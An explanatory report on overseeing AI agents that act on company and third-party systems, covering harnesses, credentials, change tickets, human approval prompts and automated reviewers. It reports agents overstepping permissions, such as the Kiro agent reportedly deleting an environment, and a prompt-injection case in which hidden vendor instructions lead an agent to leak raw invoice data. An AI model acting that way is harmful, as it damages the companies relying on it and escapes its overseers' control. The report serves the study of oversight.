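# Overseeing AI agents that act for companies on systems the companies do not fully control

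## How AI agents act for a company

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can plan a step, act on a computer system, observe the result and act again. Language models are the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a chatbot produces an answer, a person decides what to do with it, but an agent can edit a file, run a command, submit an expense claim or send an email itself. Companies use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers. The systems the agents act on often belong to someone else, such as a cloud provider or a business partner.

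People oversee an agent when they can see what it does, understand it and step in. How well they can do that depends on what the model produces, what other software does with that output, and whose computers carry out the resulting actions.

### From text to action

A language model only generates text, so it needs other software to open a database or send a message. Engineers call this software the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt that contains standing instructions, the user's request, a description of the computer the agent is running on, and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. It sends the prompt to the model, which generates either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, a short structured piece of text that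 names one tool and fills in its inputs. If the model generates a request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message without a tool call.

One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls this way, without the user having to do anything more until the last call is done. The prompt grows with each pass. When it nears the model's input limit, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, so on a long job the model may be working from a summary of its earlier steps.

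Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, reduce the cycle to plan, act, observe and repeat, and they do not count a system without it as an agent. They also warn that these verbs do not imply human-like understanding. An agent "plans" in the sense that its output looks like what a person would write when planning.

Since the model can only request an action, the harness can hold the request, show it to someone, or refuse it. Most of the checks that a company can place on an agent are in the harness or in the system that receives the request. The harness does not control everything. Codex, for example, runs its own commands in a sandbox that limits their access to files and the network, but the sandbox does not cover tools that a user connects from elsewhere, which have to enforce their own limits.

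(The word "harness" has loose edges. Reid and colleagues reserve it for the software that runs the loop and call the added tools and memory a scaffold. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses it for everything through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and produces effects outside itself. The broad sense is the handier one for oversight, because a gap in any of those parts can let a bad action through.)

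To act on another system, an agent also needs a credential, which is a key, token or password that the system accepts as proof of a right to enter. The system checks the credential, looks up what its holder may do, and carries out the request. It does not normally check whether the request is sensible or whether any person knows about it. This is why *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, treats an agent's privileges as directly setting how much risk it can introduce. A thief who steals the agent's key gets the same privileges, and the logs will look ordinary.

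In practice, what matters most about those privileges is whether an agent can reach systems outside a sandbox, either the company's own or external ones, and whether it can write or only read. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, makes both distinctions. Some newer agents blur them because their main tool is an ordinary computer with a browser, which lets them do nearly anything a person could do by clicking and typing at the same screen.

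### A billing error, start to finish

Suppose a company sells subscriptions, and a customer complains of being charged twice in October. A clerk in the finance team asks an agent to find out why and fix the problem.

The agent first looks up the customer's record in the company's database and finds two invoices, issued a minute apart. The harness adds the record to the prompt, and the model then requests the list of scheduled jobs in the company's account at its cloud provider, whose computers run the billing program. The list shows two invoicing jobs where the model expected one, so the agent switches off the second. The provider's system checks that the key has permission to change settings and applies the change at once. This stops the fault from recurring, but the customer has still paid twice, so the agent emails the payment processor, a supplier that collects card payments for the company,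 to request a refund of the second charge. It then tells the clerk that it has found and fixed the cause and requested the refund.

| Step | Who owns the system touched | Who sees the step as it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the customer record | The company | Nobody, though the database may log it |
| Switches off a job at the cloud provider | The cloud provider, which rents the company an account | Nobody, though the provider may log a change under the company's key |
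| Emails the payment processor | The company, until the message leaves; then the processor | Nobody at the company; at the processor, whoever opens the email |
| Reports that the work is done | The company, or the firm that sold it the agent | The clerk |

The clerk sees only the last row, which contains a summary the model generated. If the second job actually billed customers on annual plans and wasn't a duplicate, the summary could still be exactly the same. The company would learn of the mistake when the annual invoices failed to go out.

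The steps also differ in how easily they can be undone. Someone can switch the job back on, even if some invoices have gone missing in the meantime, but nobody can unsend the email. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, studied a sample of just under a million tool calls by its customers' agents. It judged only 0.8% of actions irreversible, giving an email to a customer as its example, but that is still roughly 8,000 actions.

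An agent can pause during the loop to ask the user a question instead of running straight through like this. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it pauses and asks whether to fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. The harness could also include a rule against submitting any claim without the user's confirmation. Whether the billing clerk hears about the cloud setting beforehand therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model and partly on how somebody configured the software around it.

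The billing agent can do more than most agents now in use. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that they commonly used internal assistants whose output a person or a test can check, and customer-facing agents that follow a tight script. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise companies to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that reads customer records and changes live billing settings falls outside that advice.

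### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

A human is in the loop when an action cannot go ahead until a person approves it, and on the loop when actions go ahead while a person watches and can step in. *Classifying human-AI agent interaction*, a guide from the software company Red Hat, describes people in this second role following an agent's progress through alerts or dashboards. If the person is away, the work stops in the first arrangement but continues unwatched in the second.

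The billing clerk only set a goal and read the result, so the clerk was neither in the loop nor on it. If the harness had displayed the change to the cloud setting and waited for the clerk to approve it, the clerk would have been in the loop for that one step. With a live feed of the tool calls and a stop button, the clerk would have been on the loop. But because the setting changes instantly, the button could only have prevented later actions.

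Writers on the subject do not keep to these definitions, which makes published figures hard to compare. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to three older uses. In aviation the human was there to prevent harm, in debates over autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback and labelled data from which a system could learn. With agents, they argue, all of this lands on the user, who is trying to get a job done and is now supposed to supervise it as well. (Users who face a stream of approval requests tend to stop reading them closely, an effect that goes by the name of approval fatigue.)

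IMDA describes four levels of human involvement instead of two. At the highest level, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment, and at the third, only for critical ones, such as a payment above a set amount. At the lowest level, the agent needs no approval and a human "observes", which in IMDA's description includes audits after the fact. A person who reads the log a month later can learn a good deal from it but can no longer step in, so such an audit is not oversight on the loop in the sense given above.

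The most reassuring figure in Anthropic's study of tool calls, that 73% of them appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", also needs careful reading. The phrase covers more than approval before an action, so the figure doesn't mean that people approved three-quarters of the actions in advance. Claude classified the calls from the limited context around each one, and privacy rules kept researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The figure could be too high, or it could be too low if customers have people check the work at a later stage that Anthropic can't see.

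### Who is involved

Four parties influence what an agent does. The deploying company is the organisation the agent acts for, whether it built or bought the agent. In the billing case it is also the principal, the person or organisation whose authority the agent uses. The model developer trains the language model. The agent supplier packages a model with a harness and tools and sells the result; Reid and colleagues give Microsoft Copilot Studio and Amazon Bedrock Agents as examples. The fourth party is the owner of the system the agent acts on. For the billing agent, this was first the company itself, then the cloud provider, then the payment processor.

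The model developer, the agent supplier, the deploying company and the system's owner can each do different things about a bad action. The developer's training affects how readily a model stops to ask, but the developer sees little of what happens afterwards. Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably tell which requests to its models belong to the same piece of work. The agent supplier decides what approval settings and logs the product offers. The deploying company chooses among those settings, sets the task and provides the credentials. The system's owner decides what each credential permits, and may hold the only independent record of what the agent did with it.

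One firm can fill several of these roles. Anthropic trains Claude and also sells Claude Code, a coding agent built on it, while a company that builds its own agent has no agent supplier. When different firms fill the roles, the deploying company depends on controls it cannot set alone. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the parties share.

### How many agents, and doing what

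Some companies already have more agents than staff. According to *Outnumbered* (Lazzaro, 2026), ClickUp, which makes software for managing projects and documents, had around 3,000 internal agents and 1,300 employees in May 2026. That is about 2.3 agents per person, which the article's headline rounds up to three to one. Days later, the company cut 22% of its staff, according to The Next Web's *ClickUp cuts 22 per cent of staff*. If the cut came out of the 1,300, about 1,010 people remained, which made the ratio roughly three to one.

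Zeb Evans, ClickUp's chief executive, told Lazzaro that the company's agents cannot delete anything or merge code into its live product. They can, however, message people. An employee who set up an agent to coordinate webinars told it that confirming a moderator was important, and it began tagging her colleagues as if there were an emergency. The mistake was harmless, and her colleagues saw it first.

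ClickUp is an extreme case, and it sells agents to customers, so it has reason to promote them. Lazzaro also cites a KPMG survey from the first quarter of 2026 in which 14% of businesses were deploying agents and 9% were coordinating several across their workflows.

Most of what researchers know about agents comes from software work, which accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. No other field exceeded a few percent. The sample covers one developer's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. It counts calls rather than agents, which inflates the share of coding because a coding agent may edit the same file repeatedly. Still, there is a good reason agents caught on first in software. Reid and colleagues point out that a program can check another program's output and that errors surface quickly, which helps in both training and using the model. In law, a qualified practitioner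 has to judge the result.

This limits how widely the evidence applies. A programmer who supervises a coding agent can usually read what it wrote, run the tests and restore an earlier version. The billing clerk may not know what a scheduled job is, and no test exists for an email to a payment processor. Oversight that works for the programmer may not work for the clerk, and oversight that already fails for the programmer will probably fail for the clerk too.

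Evans described the change at ClickUp as a shift "from actually doing and waiting on the work, to reviewing the work". In many companies the waiting came from handoffs, points where work stops until another person picks it up, reviews it or approves it. Without an agent, the clerk would probably have had to ask an engineer to work in the cloud account, and the engineer might have known what the second job was for. When an agent does the whole task in one run, the company has to work out how to know what its agents do, what it loses without the handoffs, and what oversight still works.

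## What manual tickets and approvals do

The billing clerk would probably have reached an engineer through a ticket, a written request for a change or for access that waits in a queue until someone approves it or carries it out. If the engineer had then left the second invoicing job running, crediting the ticket with preventing the mistake would be too imprecise, because a ticket serves several functions and software can take over some of them much more easily than others.

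A ticket delays a change and brings in a second reader, who may know things the requester doesn't. It separates duties, so that no one approves their own request. It leaves a written record of who wanted what and why, and it notifies other teams whose systems the change could disturb. It also limits how many changes happen in a day, because people can only get through so many tickets, though few companies set up a queue for that purpose.

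Separation of duties mainly guards against one person having full control of a process, and does not guarantee that a second person reads each change. If a colleague clicks "approve" without reading, the duties are still separate and an auditor may be satisfied, but nobody has checked the change. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), a survey report from a research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google Cloud, notes that regulators often require separation of duties, and gives the security standard for payment card data as an example.

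### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Many companies sort changes to their computer systems using terms from ITIL, a body of guidance on running IT services. A standard change is routine and low in risk, such as installing an approved program on a laptop. It follows a written procedure and is approved in advance, so nobody has to approve it each time. A normal change needs someone to assess and authorise it before it goes ahead. An emergency change can't wait, usually because it ends an outage or closes a security hole, so a few people approve it quickly and complete the paperwork afterwards.

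A change advisory board has traditionally decided on the more significant normal changes. Its members come from outside the team proposing the change and meet to review the plan. DORA considers these boards good at informing people about a change but worse at catching errors, because people so far from the work may not understand what the change will do.

Switching off a live billing job would have been a normal change at most companies. In effect, the billing agent treated it as a standard change, because its credential was the only approval it needed. This stretches the idea of a standard change, which is safe to approve in advance because the steps are the same every time. An agent works out its steps as it goes and can reach the same goal differently each time.

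People get around slow processes too. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that when a process is too heavy, teams bypass it for urgent changes and create an informal one that leaves no record. It recommends matching approvals to the technical scope and business impact of each change. The guidance covers changes that people make to agents, such as a new model or tool, but the same reasoning applies to changes that agents make.

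### One access change, done twice

Suppose a marketing analyst wants to know how long customers keep their subscriptions and asks for access to the customer database. The table shows how the request would move through a typical ticket queue and how an agent with permission to grant access would handle it. The times are invented.

| Step | By ticket | By agent |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst asks for access | Monday, 09:10 | Monday, 09:10 |
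| Her manager agrees | Monday, 14:00 | Does not happen |
| The database's owner asks why she needs home addresses | Tuesday, 11:00 | Does not happen |
| The owner approves access to subscription dates only | Wednesday, 10:00 | Does not happen |
| Access begins | Wednesday, 16:00, dates only | Monday, 09:11, all customer data |
| Written record | The ticket, with the owner's question and the answer | A log entry with the account, the permission and the time |
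| The security team hears of it | Friday, in a weekly list | Monday, 09:11, in an automatic message |

The ticket took almost 55 hours, and people probably spent fifteen minutes of that reading and typing. The customers' addresses stayed private because the owner asked one question on Tuesday morning. If the owner had approved the request without asking it, the analyst would still have got the addresses, two days later.

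The record and the notice are easy to keep when the process is automated. Software can log every command, which few people bother to do by hand, and can message every affected team within a second. But the log won't show why the analyst received access unless the harness also saves her request, and the security team learns of the change too late to object. If the team receives hundreds of such messages a day, it may stop reading them.

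A company can also easily keep duties separate by making sure the agent's credential cannot approve what the agent proposes. Independent judgement is harder to keep because it takes time from someone who knows the database, which is the time the company hoped to save. A simple timer could add back the delay, but the company would then lose the speed it bought the agent for, and the delay achieves little if nobody looks at the change in the meantime.

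Some companies have already automated most of their ticket handling. ServiceNow, whose ticketing software many companies use, says that 90% of the tickets at its own IT service desk now go from first contact to resolution without a person. *ServiceNow Ran Agentic AI on Itself. Here's What Happened…* (Walker, 2026) also reports that the company's sales staff used to wait four days on average for answers from its finance team and now wait eight seconds. ServiceNow moved 85% of its service desk staff to other jobs, and the remaining 15% oversee the agents and handle unusual cases.

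ServiceNow sells these agents, so it has an interest in the figures, and Walker gives no error rate or count of reopened tickets. Service desk tickets also include many requests for help that change nothing important, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how the company handles risky changes. The tickets still serve as a record of the work, although people at the service desk handle only one in ten.

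### The argument that agents remove a safeguard

The usual worry about agents is that errors people used to catch will go uncaught, because agents act without the tickets that slowed changes down and gave people time to notice them.

Tickets almost certainly slow things down, as in ServiceNow's four-day example. It is far less clear that the delay helped anyone catch errors, and the main evidence against this is the 2019 DORA survey. DORA asked almost 1,000 people who work in or near software teams how their organisation approves changes. It also asked how often they release software, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly they recover from failures, and what share of changes cause a failure that needs fixing. It then sorted the teams into four groups, from elite to low performers, and looked for statistical links between approval and performance.

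Respondents whose significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that such approval went with a lower failure rate. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals slow the process and lead teams to release larger batches less often, and that this goes with more failures. For example, if a board meets once a month, a team saves up a month of changes and releases them together. When something breaks, the team may have to check forty changes instead of one.

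The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against approvals than it appears, because part of the link is built into DORA's definition of a low performer. That definition includes slow and infrequent releases, which a monthly board produces by design. The finding on failure rates matters more here and does not have this problem, but DORA surveyed people at a single point in time, so it could not tell whether the approvals or the failures came first. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after a bad release, which would make approval look useless even if it helped.

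The sample is also a weakness. DORA had no list of everyone in the field, so it advertised the survey through mailing lists and social media and asked people to pass it on. It accepts that this probably limited the sample to organisations familiar with DevOps, a way of working in which teams release small changes often and automate much of the process. People who work that way may already have had a low opinion of change boards.

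Even if the survey's findings are correct, they can't show that agents are safe without approval. People wrote nearly all the changes in 2019, and DORA did not compare approval with no review at all. It recommended that a colleague on the same team review every change, backed by automated tests and monitoring. If an agent changes a live setting and nobody reads the change, neither the old board nor a colleague has reviewed it. The survey was also about software, so it has no bearing on whether someone should have read the billing agent's email to the payment processor.

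The survey does support the claim that waiting and checking are different things. More recent figures from LinearB, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, are consistent with this. According to LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026), code changes made with AI wait 4.6 times longer before anyone reviews them, but the reviewers then finish twice as fast. The changes may be simpler, or the reviewers may be skimming.

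Some agents act without tickets, but others use them. ITSM.tools' *Why AI Agent Governance Belongs in ITSM*, written by a marketer at the service desk software company ManageEngine, notes that agents at some organisations already open change tickets and grant access themselves. An agent can file a ticket and wait for an answer, but if other software approves it a second later, the company has a record of the request that no person reviewed before approval.

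Automated tests can still catch an error before a change goes live, and monitoring can catch it soon after, in time for someone to reverse the change. These checks suit software, but they would have done little about the analyst's access to home addresses, because that access didn't break anything.

### More changes than people can read

The argument is stronger if it is based on the volume of changes rather than on delay. Tickets kept the number of changes close to the number that people could read. Agents increase the number of changes, but people have no more time to read them.

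Suppose a team can properly review 50 changes a day and produces 40. If agents double its output to 80, then 30 changes a day either join a queue or get less attention. If they all queue, the backlog reaches 150 after a five-day week, which is three full days of review, and reviewers will eventually be pressed to work faster.

*Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the number of changes Spotify's engineers accepted into the main body of code each month more than doubled with AI. The company responded by reworking its testing, monitoring and ability to roll changes back. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a report by the programming-tool maker JetBrains in which teams say that reviews are under pressure.

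DORA's later surveys suggest that the extra volume does harm. According to DX Coach's *AI Impact Brief*, DORA's 2024 survey associated a 25% increase in AI adoption with a 7.2% drop in software delivery stability, and DORA named larger batches as a likely cause. Its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people again linked AI adoption to lower stability. In presenting the 2025 results, Google Cloud explains that more changes lead to instability when a team lacks strong automated testing, good version control and fast feedback.

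This fits poorly with DORA's central message in 2019, that speed and stability go together. The 2019 report argued against heavy approval partly because the fastest teams were also the most stable. By 2025, AI was improving throughput "often at the cost of stability", as Harvey (2025) summarizes in *DORA 2025*. The later surveys make it risky to assume that what was true of fast human teams in 2019 is also true of teams whose speed comes from AI, though they do not show that change boards would have helped.

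Faros, a company that sells software for measuring engineering work, reported a more alarming result. In two years of data from 22,000 developers, production incidents per code change rose by 242.7%, to about 3.4 times the earlier level. Unlike DORA, Faros measured activity directly instead of asking people about it. But much else can change at a company in two years, including how diligently people log incidents, and Faros sells a remedy for the problem it describes.

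### Amazon's outages

In early 2026 many people heard two episodes from different parts of Amazon as one story, in which an Amazon coding agent caused an outage at AWS, the company's cloud business, and Amazon then made senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputes the press accounts of both episodes.

The AWS disruption in December 2025 affected Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their spending, and, according to the Financial Times, lasted 13 hours. The newspaper's sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* adds that Kiro's changes normally need sign-off from two people. In this case, the agent had its operator's permissions, which were wider than intended.

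Amazon blames a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account) and calls the event user error that could have happened with any tool or by hand. It stresses that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the disruption. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action.

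Both accounts involve an AI tool and overly broad permissions, and they differ mainly over which to call the cause. If The Verge is right about the two sign-offs, AWS already had a rule separating duties, but the credential let the agent act without those sign-offs. Such a rule works only if the system that receives the request enforces it. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack notes that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents.

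In March 2026, after its website and app had gone down for nearly six hours, Amazon's retail business prepared a briefing note for an internal meeting. The note, described in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a run of incidents. In it, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

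Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times claim that someone removed the reference to generative AI from a document for the meeting before the meeting began. The newspaper had seen two versions of the document.

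NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers working on them had to get two people to review each change and record it in an approval tool. The reported rules depend on how important the system is, not on whether AI helped write the change. That may be why Amazon can deny having special rules for AI, but it doesn't explain the sentence in Treadwell's note.

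The same documents contain the best evidence for the old process. Someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval, and it caused the March 5 outage, in which the company lost 6.3 million orders. A reviewer might have stopped the change, or might have approved it without reading it. Treadwell called the new rules "controlled friction" and described them as a temporary measure while the company invested in automated safeguards.

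## Human approval of every action

Many agents apply a stricter check than a ticket queue by asking the user to approve each tool call that could change something. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found this kind of approval in 15.

Wang and colleagues also make the best case for having a human approve every action. A user who asks an agent to "fix this bug" doesn't mention most of the things they would object to, and even a much better model cannot recover information the user never gave. Wang and colleagues do not think a second model can approve actions in the user's place, partly because instructions planted in a document could mislead both models.

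The case against approving every action runs as follows:

1. Approval protects only if the approver pays attention.
2. Attention falls as requests mount.
3. Requests grow with the number of agents.
4. So, past some volume, more approval adds little safety.

The evidence suggests that approval often fails before reviewers have had time to tire, although approval fatigue is the best-known part of this argument.

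### What an approver can see

Attention does little good if the request leaves out what matters. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever allows it also allows whatever code the file contains. The example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt contained too little for the user to judge the action. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, so nobody was looking at all. (A few reports fall into both groups.)

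*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Someone could read the whole request and still allow it, because the problem is how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

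One experiment tested how much the design of the approval prompt matters. Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary short description of the action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact inputs of the tool call lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of every earlier step lowered it to 32.5%. A fourth version had the same facts as the log but arranged them around one statement of what the action would do, and people approved 24.2%. With only 20 people in each group, the gap between the last two versions could be chance, but the overall drop from 55% is much harder to explain that way.

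If the prompt is at fault, a company could keep human reviewers and improve the prompts, but better prompts take longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the best one, so the same person gets through about half as many requests. People using the best prompt also refused more of the safe requests (14% against 8%) and still approved a quarter of the unsafe ones.

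Diligent people can also check the wrong thing. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested an agent's work and inspected its output, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

The billing clerk would have had the same problem, because a clerk who has just read a complaint about double billing will very likely approve a request to switch off a second invoicing job.

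### One dangerous command among the routine ones

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code would no longer ask for approval of each action by default on most plans. Instead, a second model would automatically review actions and allow or block them before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment on human approval.

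The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, though nothing dangerous ever ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command.

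The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate did not change with the length of the session.

Anthropic also reports that the software blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked 6 that the software allowed. These figures imply that both blocked 137 and both missed 110. If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the software, 943 would have been blocked, six more than the software blocked alone. On these commands, adding human approval to the automated reviewer would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

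The 13.6% may not apply directly to programmers at work. The vendor ran the study for a company that sells the automated reviewer. The testers were not working in their own codebases, so they had nothing to lose and may not have known which files mattered. They were also not security specialists. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) quotes a chart caption that calls them "paid developers". Anthropic does not report how many safe commands they refused, so readers cannot judge them on both kinds of error. Willison wants independent confirmation of other safety claims in the announcement, but he accepts that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not behave safely.

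The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Unless the study randomized when that command appeared, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been people who approved prompts quickly from the start.

The 17% catch rate early in a session seems more important than the effect of fatigue. The testers had little reason to be tired at that point, but they still missed about five in six dangerous commands. On these numbers, eliminating fatigue would raise the catch rate only from 13.6% to about 17%.

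Anthropic also looked at sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. However, the users had chosen their own mode, and people who choose different modes may also give their agents different work.

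### Why other studies find people doing better

People have done much better in independent experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the ones that went beyond the task.

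A less formal source is a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on about 409,000 decisions. Players also blocked many safe commands.

| Source | Who decided | Share of requests that were bad | Share of bad requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
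| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 75.8% |
| Yan | 34 people outside software | 39% | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | Players of a browser game | About 34% | About 66% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable because "bad" means something different in each row, from a clearly dangerous command to an unrequested phone call to an airport. Still, people did far better where a third or more of the requests were bad. Someone who has just refused two requests has more reason to read the next one carefully than someone who has approved forty harmless ones in a row. Bad requests are rare in ordinary work, so Anthropic's set-up is the most realistic of these in that respect, although its testers had less at stake than a programmer with a live database.

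Reviewers' attention may also decline over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

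Another possible explanation is that the agents improved, since all four that Yu and colleagues compared received updates in 2025. The fall in comments is not convincing evidence of habit, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, though Yu and colleagues think reviewers whose trust was justified would have kept inspecting just as closely. Stronger evidence of habit is that people who reviewed several agents became more approving of three of them by similar amounts, around nine percentage points each, but that comparison includes very few reviewers. Because the study did not measure code quality, it cannot show whether reviewers became complacent or had good reason to trust the agents more.

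### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, a further sign that they approve out of habit. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither figure is strong evidence on its own, because most requests are safe and a careful person would approve them too.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous and 20 are harmless but unwanted. A user who reads every request and refuses those 30 has an approval rate of 97%, the same as a user who refuses 30 at random without reading any and most likely stops none of the dangerous ones. Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous, and the planted command in the tester study provided that knowledge.

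Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are able to say no. But people often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, which has little to do with spotting a dangerous command.

### Users who turn the prompts off

Many people avoid answering approval prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. The 62% includes both people who stopped using prompts entirely and people who clicked "don't ask again" once.

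Users can also write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also says that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. The share of users who have effectively opted out of approval is almost half if those are percentages of all users, or about a quarter if they are percentages of those who wrote rules.

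Outside counts are lower. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Of these files, 14.5% let the agent run any Python program without asking, and 22.2% let it delete files without asking. Only 1.1% contained a rule that forbade anything. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) found broad permission to execute programs in 12.6% of the 533 published agent setups that included settings or hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points). Neither sample represents developers in general, since both consist of files that people made public.

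Counts like these can also exaggerate the danger. UpGuard lists permission to run "find", a command that searches for files, as risky because the command can also launch other programs. Of the files UpGuard examined, 29% allowed it. Kapner and colleagues also counted this permission as risky until they checked Claude Code's documentation and learned that it does not cover using "find" to launch other programs. They then removed 62 findings.

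Users who turn off approval prompts may still be supervising their agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on Anthropic's usage data, says new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) notes that experienced users in the same data also interrupt their agents more often. Some users, then, have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. This may be sensible for a coding agent when users can restore an earlier version of its work.

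In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, such as running a privileged command or reading a file of secrets. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code they review.

Warnings may not help much. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably didn't cause the carelessness, but it evidently didn't stop it. The figures are self-reported and come from a sample recruited largely through LinkedIn and a paid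 survey site.

### More agents, more requests

Wang and colleagues estimate that one coding task, such as reorganising the part of a program that handles logins, can trigger dozens of approval prompts. Agent use is also growing fast. Wu and colleagues cite surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Anthropic says the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025, and that people who use Claude Code now average 20 hours a week with it.

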